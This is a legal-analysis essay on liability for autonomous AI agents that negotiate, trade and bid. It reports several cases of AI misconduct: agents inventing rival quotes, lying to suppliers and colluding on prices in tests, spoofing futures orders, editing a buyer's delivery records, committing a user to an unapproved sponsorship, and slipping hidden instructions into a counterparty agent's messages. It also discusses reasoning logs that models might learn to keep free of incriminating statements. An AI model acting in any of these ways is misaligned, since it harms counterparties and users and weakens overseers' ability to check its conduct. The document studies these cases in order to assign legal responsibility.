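Both sides in the Amazon case offered a way to assign an agent's intent. Perplexity argued that any intent the assistant had belonged to the user, because software "has no 'intent' apart from what the user directs it to do". That works well when the user has asked for the purchase, but when nobody asked for an intrusion, it implies that there was no intent at all. Amazon argued that the assistant's autonomous actions belonged to Perplexity, whose servers directed it. But Perplexity's engineers would know no more about a particular break-in than the user did. The judges decided the case on access, so they didn't have to choose between these arguments.

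Courts generally expect the deployer's intent to cover the unauthorized part of the access. A prosecutor could argue that the deployer showed enough intent by sending the agent to the website, but sending an agent to a supplier's public catalog shows no intention to enter the supplier's payroll system.

The result is much the same in England, though the reasoning differs. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only if a person intends to gain access to a program or data and knows that the access is unauthorized, so it does not cover a deployer who was merely careless.

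As with spoofing, leaving the agent running after a clear warning starts to look intentional. Before such a warning, the site owner's better claims may be for breach of the site's terms or for carelessness in how the deployer set up and supervised the agent.

### Hidden instructions to the other side's agent

An agent can also tamper with its counterparty's software by slipping instructions into a message, as one did in the MIT competition. The law could plausibly treat this as fair play, fraud or computer misuse.

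The argument for treating open persuasion of an AI agent as fair play is that a company that sends a gullible negotiator into a market should bear the loss. Timber Hill had to bear the consequences of its robot's weakness, and a human buyer may lawfully use flattery, urgency or a clever argument on a human seller. On this view, it should also be lawful to put an argument openly to an AI agent, even if the argument works only because the agent is bad at arguing.

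Hidden instructions differ from bargaining because they bypass the negotiation. A buyer who talks a junior salesperson into a discount is bargaining, but one who forges a memo from the salesperson's manager ordering the discount is committing fraud. A bare command is neither true nor false, so after the Eisenberg and Peraire-Bueno rulings a defendant could argue that issuing one was not a lie. But a command made to look as if it came from the agent's owner misrepresents who sent it. Hiding the text from any human who might read the message is further evidence of deception, at least if a person arranged it.

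The victim's easiest remedy is probably to undo the deal. A false statement about who gave the order could be a misrepresentation, even if it was made innocently. The sender would also struggle to argue that the seller's agent had apparent authority, because the sender's own agent planted the instruction that made the seller's agent exceed its limit.

Liability for computer misuse is less certain. The seller's agent exists to read incoming messages and sends the secret out itself, so the defendant could argue that it never entered the seller's computer in the sense *Van Buren* requires. But section 1030(a)(5)(A) covers intentionally causing damage by sending information or a command, even without access. A court would have to decide whether steering a model away from its owner's instructions makes the system less reliable in the statute's sense. I think it should count as damage when the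 text changes how the agent behaves afterwards, for example by altering its stored notes, but a single bad answer probably shouldn't.

If the hidden text extracts a secret, such as the lowest price a seller will accept, trade secrets law may fit better. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. The seller must have taken reasonable steps to protect the information, and giving it to an agent that reveals it easily may not count as reasonable. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical for allegedly using crafted inputs to extract the tool's confidential instructions. No court seems to have decided whether such a claim succeeds, let alone whether it would if the defendant's agent chose the tactic on its own.

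### The edited delivery record

The hotel chain's tender involves both a false statement and unauthorized changes to someone else's data. Suppose the chain scored bidders out of 100, with price counting for 70% and on-time deliveries for 30%.

| Bidder | Price score | On-time deliveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler, true record | 90 | 88% | 89.4 |
| Closest rival | 88 | 95% | 90.1 |
| Wholesaler, edited record | 90 | 97% | 92.1 |

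Unlike the Peraire-Bueno brothers, the wholesaler can't argue that the false data had no effect, because the false figure decided the contract. The hotel chain can probably cancel the contract for misrepresentation.

A hacking claim would be harder to win, even before the question of intent. The agent had a login to submit its bid, and the chain's system let it edit the file. Citing *Van Buren*, the wholesaler would argue that the agent was therefore allowed to access the file. The chain would reply that a bidder's login covers the bidder's own documents, not the records used to judge them, and that failing to block access to those records doesn't authorize it. The chain has the better argument if its software stored those records separately, and a weaker one if it put them in the same shared folder as the bid forms. It could count the cost of investigating and correcting the file as a loss.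 The extra money it spent on a less reliable supplier probably wouldn't count, because the Supreme Court reads the statute's definition of loss as covering mainly technical harm.

The rival that should have won is in a weaker legal position than the hotel chain, because it had no contract with the wholesaler and owned none of the data. American courts recognize a claim for interfering with a business's expected contracts, but most require the interference to be intentional, and nobody at the wholesaler intended it. The rival's most practical course may be to ask the hotel chain to run the tender again.

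## When does the developer have to pay instead of the deployer?

The developer rarely has to pay when the victim has lost only money. American and English courts seldom make a company pay for carelessness that costs a stranger money without injuring anybody or damaging anything, and the EU's new product liability rules don't cover such losses. A deployer that has compensated the victim can try to recover the money from the developer, but the contract between the two companies usually prevents this.

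Suppose the wholesaler bought 20,000 cases of gin at $18, and a court finds that the distiller would have charged $21 if the agent hadn't invented a rival's quote. The distiller has lost $60,000. It needs to look to the companies behind the agent only if the wholesaler can't pay, for example because it is bankrupt. There may be two such companies, one that trained the language model and one that built a negotiating product on it.

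### Carelessness that costs only money

In a negligence claim, the distiller would have to show that a developer owed it a duty of care, broke that duty and so caused the loss. The duty is the hardest of these to show. Pure economic loss is a loss of money that doesn't follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that American negligence law sometimes limits claims for such losses and that product liability law consistently does, a restriction known as the economic loss rule.

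A gas leak near Los Angeles shows how strict the rule can be. It began in 2015 and lasted about four months. Thousands of households moved out temporarily, and local businesses lost customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't sue the gas company in negligence for lost income alone. The losses were easy to foresee, but the judges thought foreseeability alone wouldn't sensibly limit who could sue.

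English courts draw much the same line. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors cut the power cable to Spartan's factory. Spartan recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have made from four more batches while the power was off.

The exceptions mostly require some relationship between the two sides. In England, a company can owe a duty if it takes responsibility for a statement or task and the other side reasonably relies on it. The distiller had no dealings with either developer. It also relied on a statement from its opponent in a negotiation, and courts are reluctant to protect that kind of reliance. In *NRAM v Steel* (2018), a Scottish appeal, a borrower's lawyer carelessly told a lender that a loan was being repaid in full, and the lender gave up its security without checking its own file.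 The UK Supreme Court held that the lawyer owed the lender no duty.

One justification for these limits is that businesses can protect themselves by contract. This is reasonable for the distiller, which could have asked to see the rival's quote, but weak for the bars that overpaid for beer, because they had no way of knowing that the wholesalers' agents had fixed the price.

### Does more autonomy mean more liability?

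The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

A knife manufacturer usually isn't liable for a stabbing, because the attacker's free decision breaks the chain of causation between the sale and the injury. An AI agent's decision resembles a human one, but if it also broke the chain, there might be nobody to sue. According to Freshfields, the taskforce therefore considers it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for an agent's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

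The company that built the negotiating product faces a greater risk of liability than the company that trained the model. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that application developers may owe duties when they know their AI will be used in a specific context, while developers of general-purpose models usually won't be liable for unforeseeable uses. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* also notes that supplying software updates could support a finding that an application developer had taken on a duty of care.

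But a rule about causation doesn't create a duty, so it would help a patient injured by an autonomous system more than it would help the distiller. California's AB 316 has the same limit, since it stops developers from blaming the AI's autonomy but doesn't change the economic loss rule.

### Product liability and the EU's new directive

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. England's version, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, probably covers an AI system inside a smart fridge but not software sold by itself, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). Slaughter and May explain that even then, the Act applies only to death, injury and damage to private property.

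The EU has gone much further. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for any harm that behavior causes. It can't avoid liability by listing every possible side effect, or exclude or cap its liability to the victim by contract.

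Article 6 limits the damage covered, though the rules would otherwise suit a claim about a misbehaving agent very well. Only human beings can get compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. The preamble states that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability.

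| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The distiller sells gin too cheaply because of a lie | No. The distiller is a company, and its loss is purely economic |
| A bar owner trading under her own name overpays for kegs | No. She is a human being, but her loss is purely economic |
| The agent falsifies the hotel chain's delivery records | No. The chain is a company and uses the data for business |
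| A seller's defective agent wipes a shopper's family photos while negotiating | Yes, if restoring them costs money |

The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new rules. An agent that its developer updates every few months may therefore soon be covered. December 9 is also the deadline for national laws to match the directive, but in mid-2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

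The directive leaves other national claims in place, and these differ between countries. French law, for instance, has no general bar on recovering pure economic loss in negligence, so a French distiller would have a better chance against a careless developer than an English distiller would.

### Helping somebody else's wrong

A developer that knowingly helps its customer cheat can be liable even if the victim has lost only money, but it can be hard to prove what the developer knew. American courts generally require that the developer knew of the wrong and gave substantial help with it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued three social media companies whose services the group had used. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in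 the attack. A developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses can make a similar argument. Jitesh Thakkar avoided conviction even though he had written software to a spoofer's order.

If nobody at the wholesaler was dishonest, there may also be no fraud for the developer to have helped.

The developer can become liable if it learns what a particular agent is doing. Suppose a bar sends the keg messages to the company that hosts the three wholesalers' agents, and the company leaves them running. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that sold none of the products but had organized meetings for two cartels, knowing what the meetings were for. After the bar's complaint, the hosting company would also know what the agents were doing.

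### Workday as its customers' agent

A federal court in California has allowed a more direct claim against an AI vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Derek Mobley claimed that employers had used Workday's software to screen job applicants, and that it had discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only sold software, but the judge let part of the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent.

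The agent in this theory is Workday, the company, so the ruling doesn't conflict with the rule that software can't be an agent. The judge relied on the wording of the discrimination statutes. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the statutes' definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer, and an older ruling made agents liable when employers delegated traditional functions to them. Mobley had alleged that employers delegated one such function, rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools. The judge decided only that the claim could proceed, not that Workday had discriminated. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that the court also allowed claims under California law in June 2026.

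A company can delegate buying gin as easily as screening applicants. A developer that hosts a negotiating agent and shapes its offers acts somewhat as Workday allegedly did. But in ordinary agency law, calling the developer the deployer's agent mainly makes the deployer liable for the developer's acts. The developer pays only if it has committed a wrong of its own, so the distiller would again have to prove dishonesty or a duty of care.

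Discrimination law avoids both problems. It allows claims for lost pay, and some of its rules prohibit practices because of their effect, without requiring proof of intent. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The judge also dismissed a state claim that Workday had aided and abetted the employers, but allowed Mobley to amend it. The reasoning should therefore apply fairly easily to housing discrimination, where the law is similar, and hardly at all to fraud.

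### Can the deployer pass on the bill?

Now suppose the wholesaler is solvent. It pays the distiller $60,000, spends $40,000 on lawyers and wants the developer to reimburse it for both. Rules limiting claims between strangers don't block this claim, because the two companies have a contract. But the developer wrote that contract and may have limited its own liability in it.

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the typical terms of such contracts. Suppliers provide the software "as is" and often warn customers not to rely on its output. They exclude lost profits and indirect losses, and cap their total liability at the fees the customer has paid. If the wholesaler pays $1,000 a month and the cap is a year's fees, it can't recover more than $12,000. It may recover less, because these contracts often exclude claims by third parties such as the distiller. Many suppliers do promise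 to cover the customer's liability to others (an indemnity), but usually only for intellectual property claims.

The law limits these terms somewhat. An English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in a supplier's standard terms, though many international contracts fall outside that rule. California doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud. Neither rule is likely to help a business that accepted an ordinary liability cap on a cheap subscription. Clifford Chance expects large customers to negotiate better terms, including access to the agent's logs, which the wholesaler would need to defend itself.

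The wholesaler also has a weak case for making the developer reimburse what it paid the distiller. It bought the gin for $60,000 less than the honest price, so that payment only returned its gain. Reimbursement would leave it with cheap gin at the developer's expense. Its real loss is the $40,000 in legal fees. A fine or triple damages over the beer kegs would also be a real loss, but courts are often reluctant to let a company pass a penalty on to someone else.

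### Insurance

Insurance might cover the legal fees, but a company can't assume its existing policies will. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so they would rarely have paid for the gin. Professional liability insurance is more relevant, but at least one American insurer, W. R. Berkley, has drafted a broad AI exclusion for that too.

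Where a policy doesn't mention AI, older exclusions still apply. Insurers generally don't cover deliberate fraud, and some American courts have held that giving back money the company should never have had isn't an insurable loss. The absence of a guilty human helps the wholesaler with the fraud exclusion, because it makes it hard for the insurer to refuse payment on that ground, just as it makes it hard for the distiller to prove deceit.

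Insurers also worry about covering developers because, as Clyde & Co point out, one defect in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Suppose a developer's policy pays up to $1 million per event, and a faulty update leads 500 agents to each cause a $60,000 loss in a negotiation. If the update counts as one event, the insurer pays $1 million of the $30 million in losses. If each negotiation counts as a separate event, the insurer could owe the full $30 million, unless the policy also has an overall limit.

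### What published tests change

Andon Labs' published results make it easier for both developers and deployers to foresee that agents may lie and fix prices, but no court seems to have ruled on how the results affect liability.

Much depends on how precisely somebody had to foresee the harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects victims to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to stress the exact and surprising chain of events. Herbosch argues that negligence law requires only the category of harm to be foreseeable. On that view, a developer whose model invented soda prices in a test can't call an invented gin quote unforeseeable. Abungu adds that developers partly choose how unpredictable their systems are, by putting performance ahead of systems people can understand, and shouldn't benefit from that choice. (His proposals cover only personal injury.)

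A test result also changes how much care is reasonable. Herbosch uses a classic American formula that requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose checking the agent's claims about rivals would cost the wholesaler $5,000 a year and prevent every lie about them, and a lie would cost a supplier $60,000. If the chance of a lie seems to be 1% a year, the expected harm is $600 a year and the wholesaler needn't check. If a published test suggests 20% is more realistic, the expected harm rises to $12,000 and the wholesaler should check.

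The calculation is different for the developer, which can protect all its customers at once. With 5,000 customers and a 1% risk for each, the expected harm is $3 million a year. A $200,000 filter that blocked even half of the lies would be well worth its cost.

Liability depends partly on who knew about the test. The developer can hardly claim to have missed published results about its own model, and it can warn all its customers in a single email. A large trading firm should probably look for such results before it deploys an agent, but a small wholesaler may not know they exist. If the developer sent a warning and the wholesaler ignored it, the wholesaler has a much weaker case against the developer. Pinsent Masons note that in England a customer's failure to follow warnings, or to step in when errors first appear, can reduce how much it recovers.

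Developers might respond by testing less, to avoid creating evidence that could be used against them. The EU directive discourages this for the harms it covers. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but showing that it didn't know about the defect isn't enough. A negligence court can similarly treat the failure to test as careless.

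### Herbosch's division of liability

Herbosch proposes dividing liability based largely on information. A victim who didn't choose to deal with the AI system, like a cyclist hit by a self-driving car, should have a claim against both the developer and the deployer. For complex systems, the developer should be liable without proof of fault, because it is best placed to make the system safer. The deployer should be liable only if relying on the system was unreasonable, given what the developer had told it and what the system was doing.

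The deployer's share of liability grows as it learns more about the system's risks. In a simple case where it has all the relevant information, its liability is almost automatic. This gives the developer a reason to disclose bad test results, since a deployer that understands the risk bears more of it. Where an AI system benefits people who don't pay for it, such as future patients, Herbosch would consider spreading part of the cost through insurance or public subsidies.

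Herbosch's scheme is sensible for accidents, but it fits a dishonest win less well. In his examples, the system's error leaves a doctor with an injured patient or a driver with a damaged car. When an agent lies about the price of gin, the wholesaler that deployed it profits, so dividing the $60,000 according to who knew more would let the wholesaler keep part of its gain. It would be fairer to make the wholesaler return the whole gain first, then use Herbosch's test to divide the legal costs and any other losses. If the wholesaler has no money, the distiller would still need a claim against the developer, and the scheme would provide one only if courts also relaxed the limits on pure economic loss.

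## Which changes to the law have been proposed, and would they close the gaps?

Two changes together would close most of the gaps, though no single proposal would close them all. The first would require deployers to take reasonable care where liability now depends on intent. The second would define market manipulation by its effect on other traders.

Existing law already lets the distiller undo the gin contract and probably lets the bars sue over the kegs, so the gaps are narrower than they may seem. The law mostly lacks a way to award fraud damages or impose a penalty when no person meant the agent to break a rule. The table shows what each proposal would probably add to American law for the wholesaler's four wins.

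| Proposal | Invented gin quote | Keg cartel | Juice futures orders | Edited delivery record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective standard | Damages if the wholesaler was careless | Less doubt about whether the companies agreed | Penalties if it was careless | Claims by the hotel chain, perhaps by the rival |
| Strict liability for deployers | Damages | Little | Little, unless a regulator can enforce it | Claims by the hotel chain, perhaps by the rival |
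| Manipulation rules based on effect | Nothing | Nothing | Penalties | Nothing |
| Agents that refuse illegal acts | Some prevention | Some prevention | Some prevention | Some prevention |
| Registration of agents | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Control, authorization and foreseeability | Perhaps a claim against the developer | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps a claim against the developer |

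### An objective standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn that a rule requiring intent may protect anyone who uses software that has none. They propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain or use the program should have to take reasonable care.

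These remedies could lead to different results in the gin case. An invented quote foreseeably misleads a supplier, so the presumption would treat the agent as having intended to deceive, and the wholesaler might have to pay however careful it had been. Under the second remedy, the distiller would have to show that the wholesaler should have tested the agent or checked its claims. Ayres and Balkin apply their ideas only to defamation and copyright, where they rely mainly on reasonable care. Reasonable care also seems the better standard for penalties, since it gives deployers a reason to be careful.

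Intent requirements exist partly to protect innocent people. If people were liable for every false statement about a politician, they would hold back true ones too. Ayres and Balkin reply that software has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They are right about the software, but the company that decides whether to use it can be frightened. A trading firm that risked a fine for every honest error might post fewer orders, and other traders would get worse prices. A reasonable care standard reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and it is still a poor basis for sending anyone to prison.

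Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed a similar rule in December 2023 in the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. As Ayres and Balkin note, it would have replaced scienter in securities law with strict liability, unless the person "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. It would have covered an agent that spoofed shares, but not one that spoofed juice futures. The bill didn't pass before that Congress ended in January 2025.

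*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes that courts use a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. This suits a case like the soda emails, where Claude Opus 5.5 planned the false prices in writing. It would also make even a careful deployer liable for its agent's fraud, but employers are already liable for an employee's fraud in much the same way.

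### Strict liability for deployers

Strict liability would make the deployer pay for the harm its agent causes, even if the deployer had been careful. The distiller would have to prove the lie and its own $60,000 loss, but not what tests a reasonable drinks wholesaler would have run. This would work only if the new rule also covered purely financial losses.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls strict liability for deployers an open legal question and warns that companies may stop using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The Institute for Law & AI answers a similar objection about developers by pointing out that strict liability only makes them pay for the harm they cause.

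That answer is especially strong when paying the victim only takes back what the deployer gained by cheating, as with the gin, and weaker when the harm exceeds the gain. Suppose the wholesaler makes $20,000 on the hotel contract, and the rival that should have won would have made $35,000. A legislature could reasonably require the deployer to pay the rival $20,000 without proof of fault, and the other $15,000 only if the deployer had been careless.

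Strict liability would do little in the juice futures example if enforcement were left to the victims, because few traders would sue over a few dollars. A regulator would need the power to claim the money for them.

### Manipulation rules based on effect

Gina-Gail Fletcher and Yesha Yadav, two American scholars of financial regulation, have criticized manipulation rules for relying so heavily on intent when software does the trading. The obvious alternative is a test based on the orders' effect on the market, like the one in the EU's Market Abuse Regulation. If Congress adopted that test for futures, the CFTC would have to show that the agent's large sell orders misled other traders, but it would not have to show that anyone at the wholesaler planned to cancel them.

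An effect-based rule might catch honest traders too, because prices sometimes move when they cancel orders. But regulators can look at how often orders are filled as well as how often they are cancelled. Other traders filled far more of Michael Coscia's small orders than of his large ones, a gap that an honest market maker would find hard to explain. A rule could depend on whether other traders had a realistic chance of filling the large orders.

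The Norwegian day traders were acquitted under a test that didn't depend on intent, which also suggests that such a rule need not punish every profitable trick.

The change would also cover a large order that misleads the market but that the trader would be happy to have filled. The current spoofing ban probably doesn't cover such orders. Congress could keep the intent requirement for criminal cases, as the EU does, and use the new test only for civil penalties.

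### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should prevent wrongdoing by building AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and that refuse illegal instructions. They focus mainly on high-stakes uses such as government, and their main examples of laws to follow are core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

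Price fixing is a crime, so an agent of this kind should refuse the keg deal. The gin quote is harder, because the agent would have to know that inventing a rival's offer is usually unlawful while bluffing about its own limit is not. In the juice futures case, the agent's decoy orders may not count as spoofing if no person meant to cancel them. O'Keefe and colleagues would address this by imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, so that the agent would have to treat its own plan to cancel as the forbidden intent.

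A model that can identify illegal conduct may still engage in it. In the vending machine tests, Claude Opus 5 colluded even though it had identified price fixing as possibly illegal. Opus 5.5 refused to collude but still lied to suppliers. Developers can apparently train a model to avoid one kind of violation without much reducing another.

Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that legislators didn't write existing law for highly capable AI agents, and that in the longer term such agents may come to influence the rules they are supposed to follow. A drinks wholesaler faces a more immediate problem, because an agent designed to follow the law will sometimes fail to do so, and somebody will still have to pay the distiller.

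### Registering agents

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties every AI agent to one or more identified people or companies. Each registered agent would carry machine-readable legal rules, and software would check its actions against those rules as the agent worked. The responsible person could also revoke the agent's authority. Existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

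A registry would first need a definition of a single agent, because one model can run as thousands of copies, and an agent can start other agents and shut them down minutes later. Yonathan Arbel and colleagues address this problem in *How to Count AIs*, a February 2026 paper on liability that Kolt cites.

An abstract by Shruti Rajagopalan, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), helps explain why registration appeals. For two thousand years, the law has treated some nonhuman things as legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each has had human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have nobody in that position. Rajagopalan concludes that the problem is enforcement, and that making agents legal persons is neither necessary nor enough to solve it.

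Registration wouldn't change any of the wholesaler's four cases, because everybody already knows whose agent it was. It would help more with an anonymous crypto trader, or with a seller who uses a second account to bid up its own whisky. Dishonest deployers have little reason to register, but exchanges and auction sites could turn away unregistered agents, as Blycha and colleagues want organizations in general to do. Registration would be harder to enforce over email, where a distiller may not know whether it is dealing with software.

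### Control, authorization and foreseeability

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would rely on existing tort law but give courts a better way to sort cases. The method draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentional action through the plans that people make and coordinate with one another. Yao uses this theory to identify facts that already matter in tort law, mainly who controlled the agent, what the user authorized and what anyone could foresee. Yao doesn't claim that AI agents share plans with their users as people do.

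A court would look at the particular step that caused the harm and ask four questions that the agent's records could answer:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as making a legal commitment, without asking for confirmation?

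Yao discusses the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent in early 2026 to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Because the agent pursued Heyneman's goal by a means he hadn't approved, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client usually isn't liable for how the contractor does the job. Under Yao's proposal, liability would fall mainly on whoever supplied an agent that could make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for approval. If the agent had pursued a different goal instead of the user's, the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

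The invented gin quote was also an unapproved means to an approved goal, so the same reasoning could shift much of the liability from the wholesaler to the developer. That seems wrong, because the gin agent made money for its user at someone else's expense, whereas the Davos agent lost its user money. Shifting the liability would also conflict with the ordinary rule on lies told with apparent authority. Yao does allow for shared blame when a user knowingly gives an agent broad authority, as the wholesaler did. But tort law would still limit claims for lost money, and the framework doesn't cover competition or securities law.

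Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Under it, an agent should get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how uncertain its advice is, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep reliable records. Requiring confirmation would have saved Heyneman from the sponsorship. It works less well for a negotiating agent, because nearly every message the agent sends affects somebody else, and a manager who has to approve 300 emails a day will soon approve them unread. Yao acknowledges that users may fall into this habit.

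### Bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act would deal directly with acts that nobody intended. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on November 19, 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would impose civil penalties on developers of the most advanced models, let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency and leave states free to adopt stronger rules.

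By December 4 the outline had become a discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before anyone formally introduces a bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

This could help the distiller if the wholesaler were bankrupt, but much would depend on whether the final law covered purely financial losses, and whether it applied to the company that built the negotiating product as well as the one that trained the model. A rule aimed at developers would not close the gaps in the deployer's liability or give the CFTC a case against the wholesaler over juice futures.

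Two other federal proposals also focus on developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would let private parties and state and federal attorneys general sue on grounds including defective design and failure to warn.

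The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has written a model state bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill would also cancel contract terms that make customers cover a developer's liability, according to the institute's one-page summary. It wouldn't apply to the wholesaler's wins, because none of them comes close to a catastrophe.

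### The EU's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did, but the victim would still have had to establish the fault.

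The Future of Life Institute (2023) criticized the proposal for relying on fault and recommended strict liability for providers of general-purpose AI. It argued that people harmed by these systems would struggle to get the evidence they needed.

The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive matters less to the distiller than it might appear, because negotiating with suppliers isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the proposal's disclosure rule wouldn't have covered the wholesaler's agent. The revised Product Liability Directive was adopted, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses. A European distiller therefore still depends on national law.

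### The case for leaving the law alone

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks English law can mostly cope without a special liability regime for AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarizes the argument that the common law is flexible and has adapted to earlier technologies. Contract, negligence and misrepresentation law still apply without a statute about AI, so victims may have a remedy.

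The Air Canada and Renault decisions support this view, since neither needed a new statute. A statute could also become outdated quickly. One written in early 2026 to deal with agents that form cartels might have seemed misdirected by September, when the newest models in the vending machine tests no longer colluded. Judges can respond to the facts of each case, and companies can allocate much of the remaining risk by contract.

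But judges can adapt the law only when somebody brings a case, and the parties often settle before a ruling, as RealPage and most of its landlord customers did. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) noted that even the taskforce's optimistic draft identified conceptual and practical challenges. The final statement also covers only private law, so it doesn't show that the rules on cartels or market manipulation are adequate.

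The argument is strongest for the gin quote, where a court could slightly extend the rules on misrepresentation and employees. It is much weaker for the juice futures and for hacking charges over the delivery record, because those depend on statutes that require intent. Judges are rightly reluctant to stretch a criminal statute to cover someone who intended nothing. Only legislators can close these gaps, though their changes could be small, like California's AB 316, which removed a single defense.

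### What logs can prove

Almost every proposal works only if someone can find out what the agent did. Yao would require developers and deployers to keep a timestamped record that reveals any tampering. It would cover instructions, messages, actions, approvals and intermediate reasoning, each of which would prove something different.

| Record | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
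| The deployer's instructions | What the deployer asked for and what it prohibited | What its managers privately hoped for |
| Messages and orders | What the agent told the other side, and when it placed and canceled orders | Why it did so |
| Information the agent had in view | That the true price was available when it sent a false one | Whether the agent used it |
| The agent's written reasoning | A plan to deceive or to cancel | Whether the plan really produced the action |
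| Staff log-ins and approvals | When a person could have seen the problem | Whether that person understood it |

The instructions and staff log-ins matter most under existing law because they are evidence of what people wanted and knew. The agent's written reasoning would matter more under a proposal like Gervais and Nay's, because a court might have to decide whether the agent's own conduct was intentional.

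Written reasoning is good evidence when the agent's actions match it closely, as they did with Opus 5.5's false soda prices. The lack of a written plan proves much less, because models don't always record what influenced them. This problem may be growing, as GPT-6 Astra is reportedly harder to monitor than OpenAI's earlier models (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

Making reasoning logs important in court could also make them less reliable. If a sentence such as "this is price fixing" could cost a developer or its customers millions of dollars, the developer has a reason to train the model not to write it, which is easier than training it not to fix prices. Courts should check the reasoning against the agent's behavior. If the agent wrote in its log that it canceled its juice orders because of news about the harvest, an expert could rerun it in a simulated market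 without the news. If it still cancels, the stated reason is probably wrong.

Deployers may also lose or delete inconvenient records, or never create them. Yao would let a court assume that missing logs would have hurt the party that controlled the logging, or require that party to disprove the claim. Either rule is fair to a company that turned off logging, but harsher on a small wholesaler whose software never offered it. Some developers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, so a duty that applied only to deployers would miss some of the best evidence.

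A law that only required a company to store its agent's orders would still favor a finance director who never looked at them. Requiring the company to review a sample every month would reduce that advantage, because a regulator could punish the company for skipping the review without proving that anyone intended to spoof.
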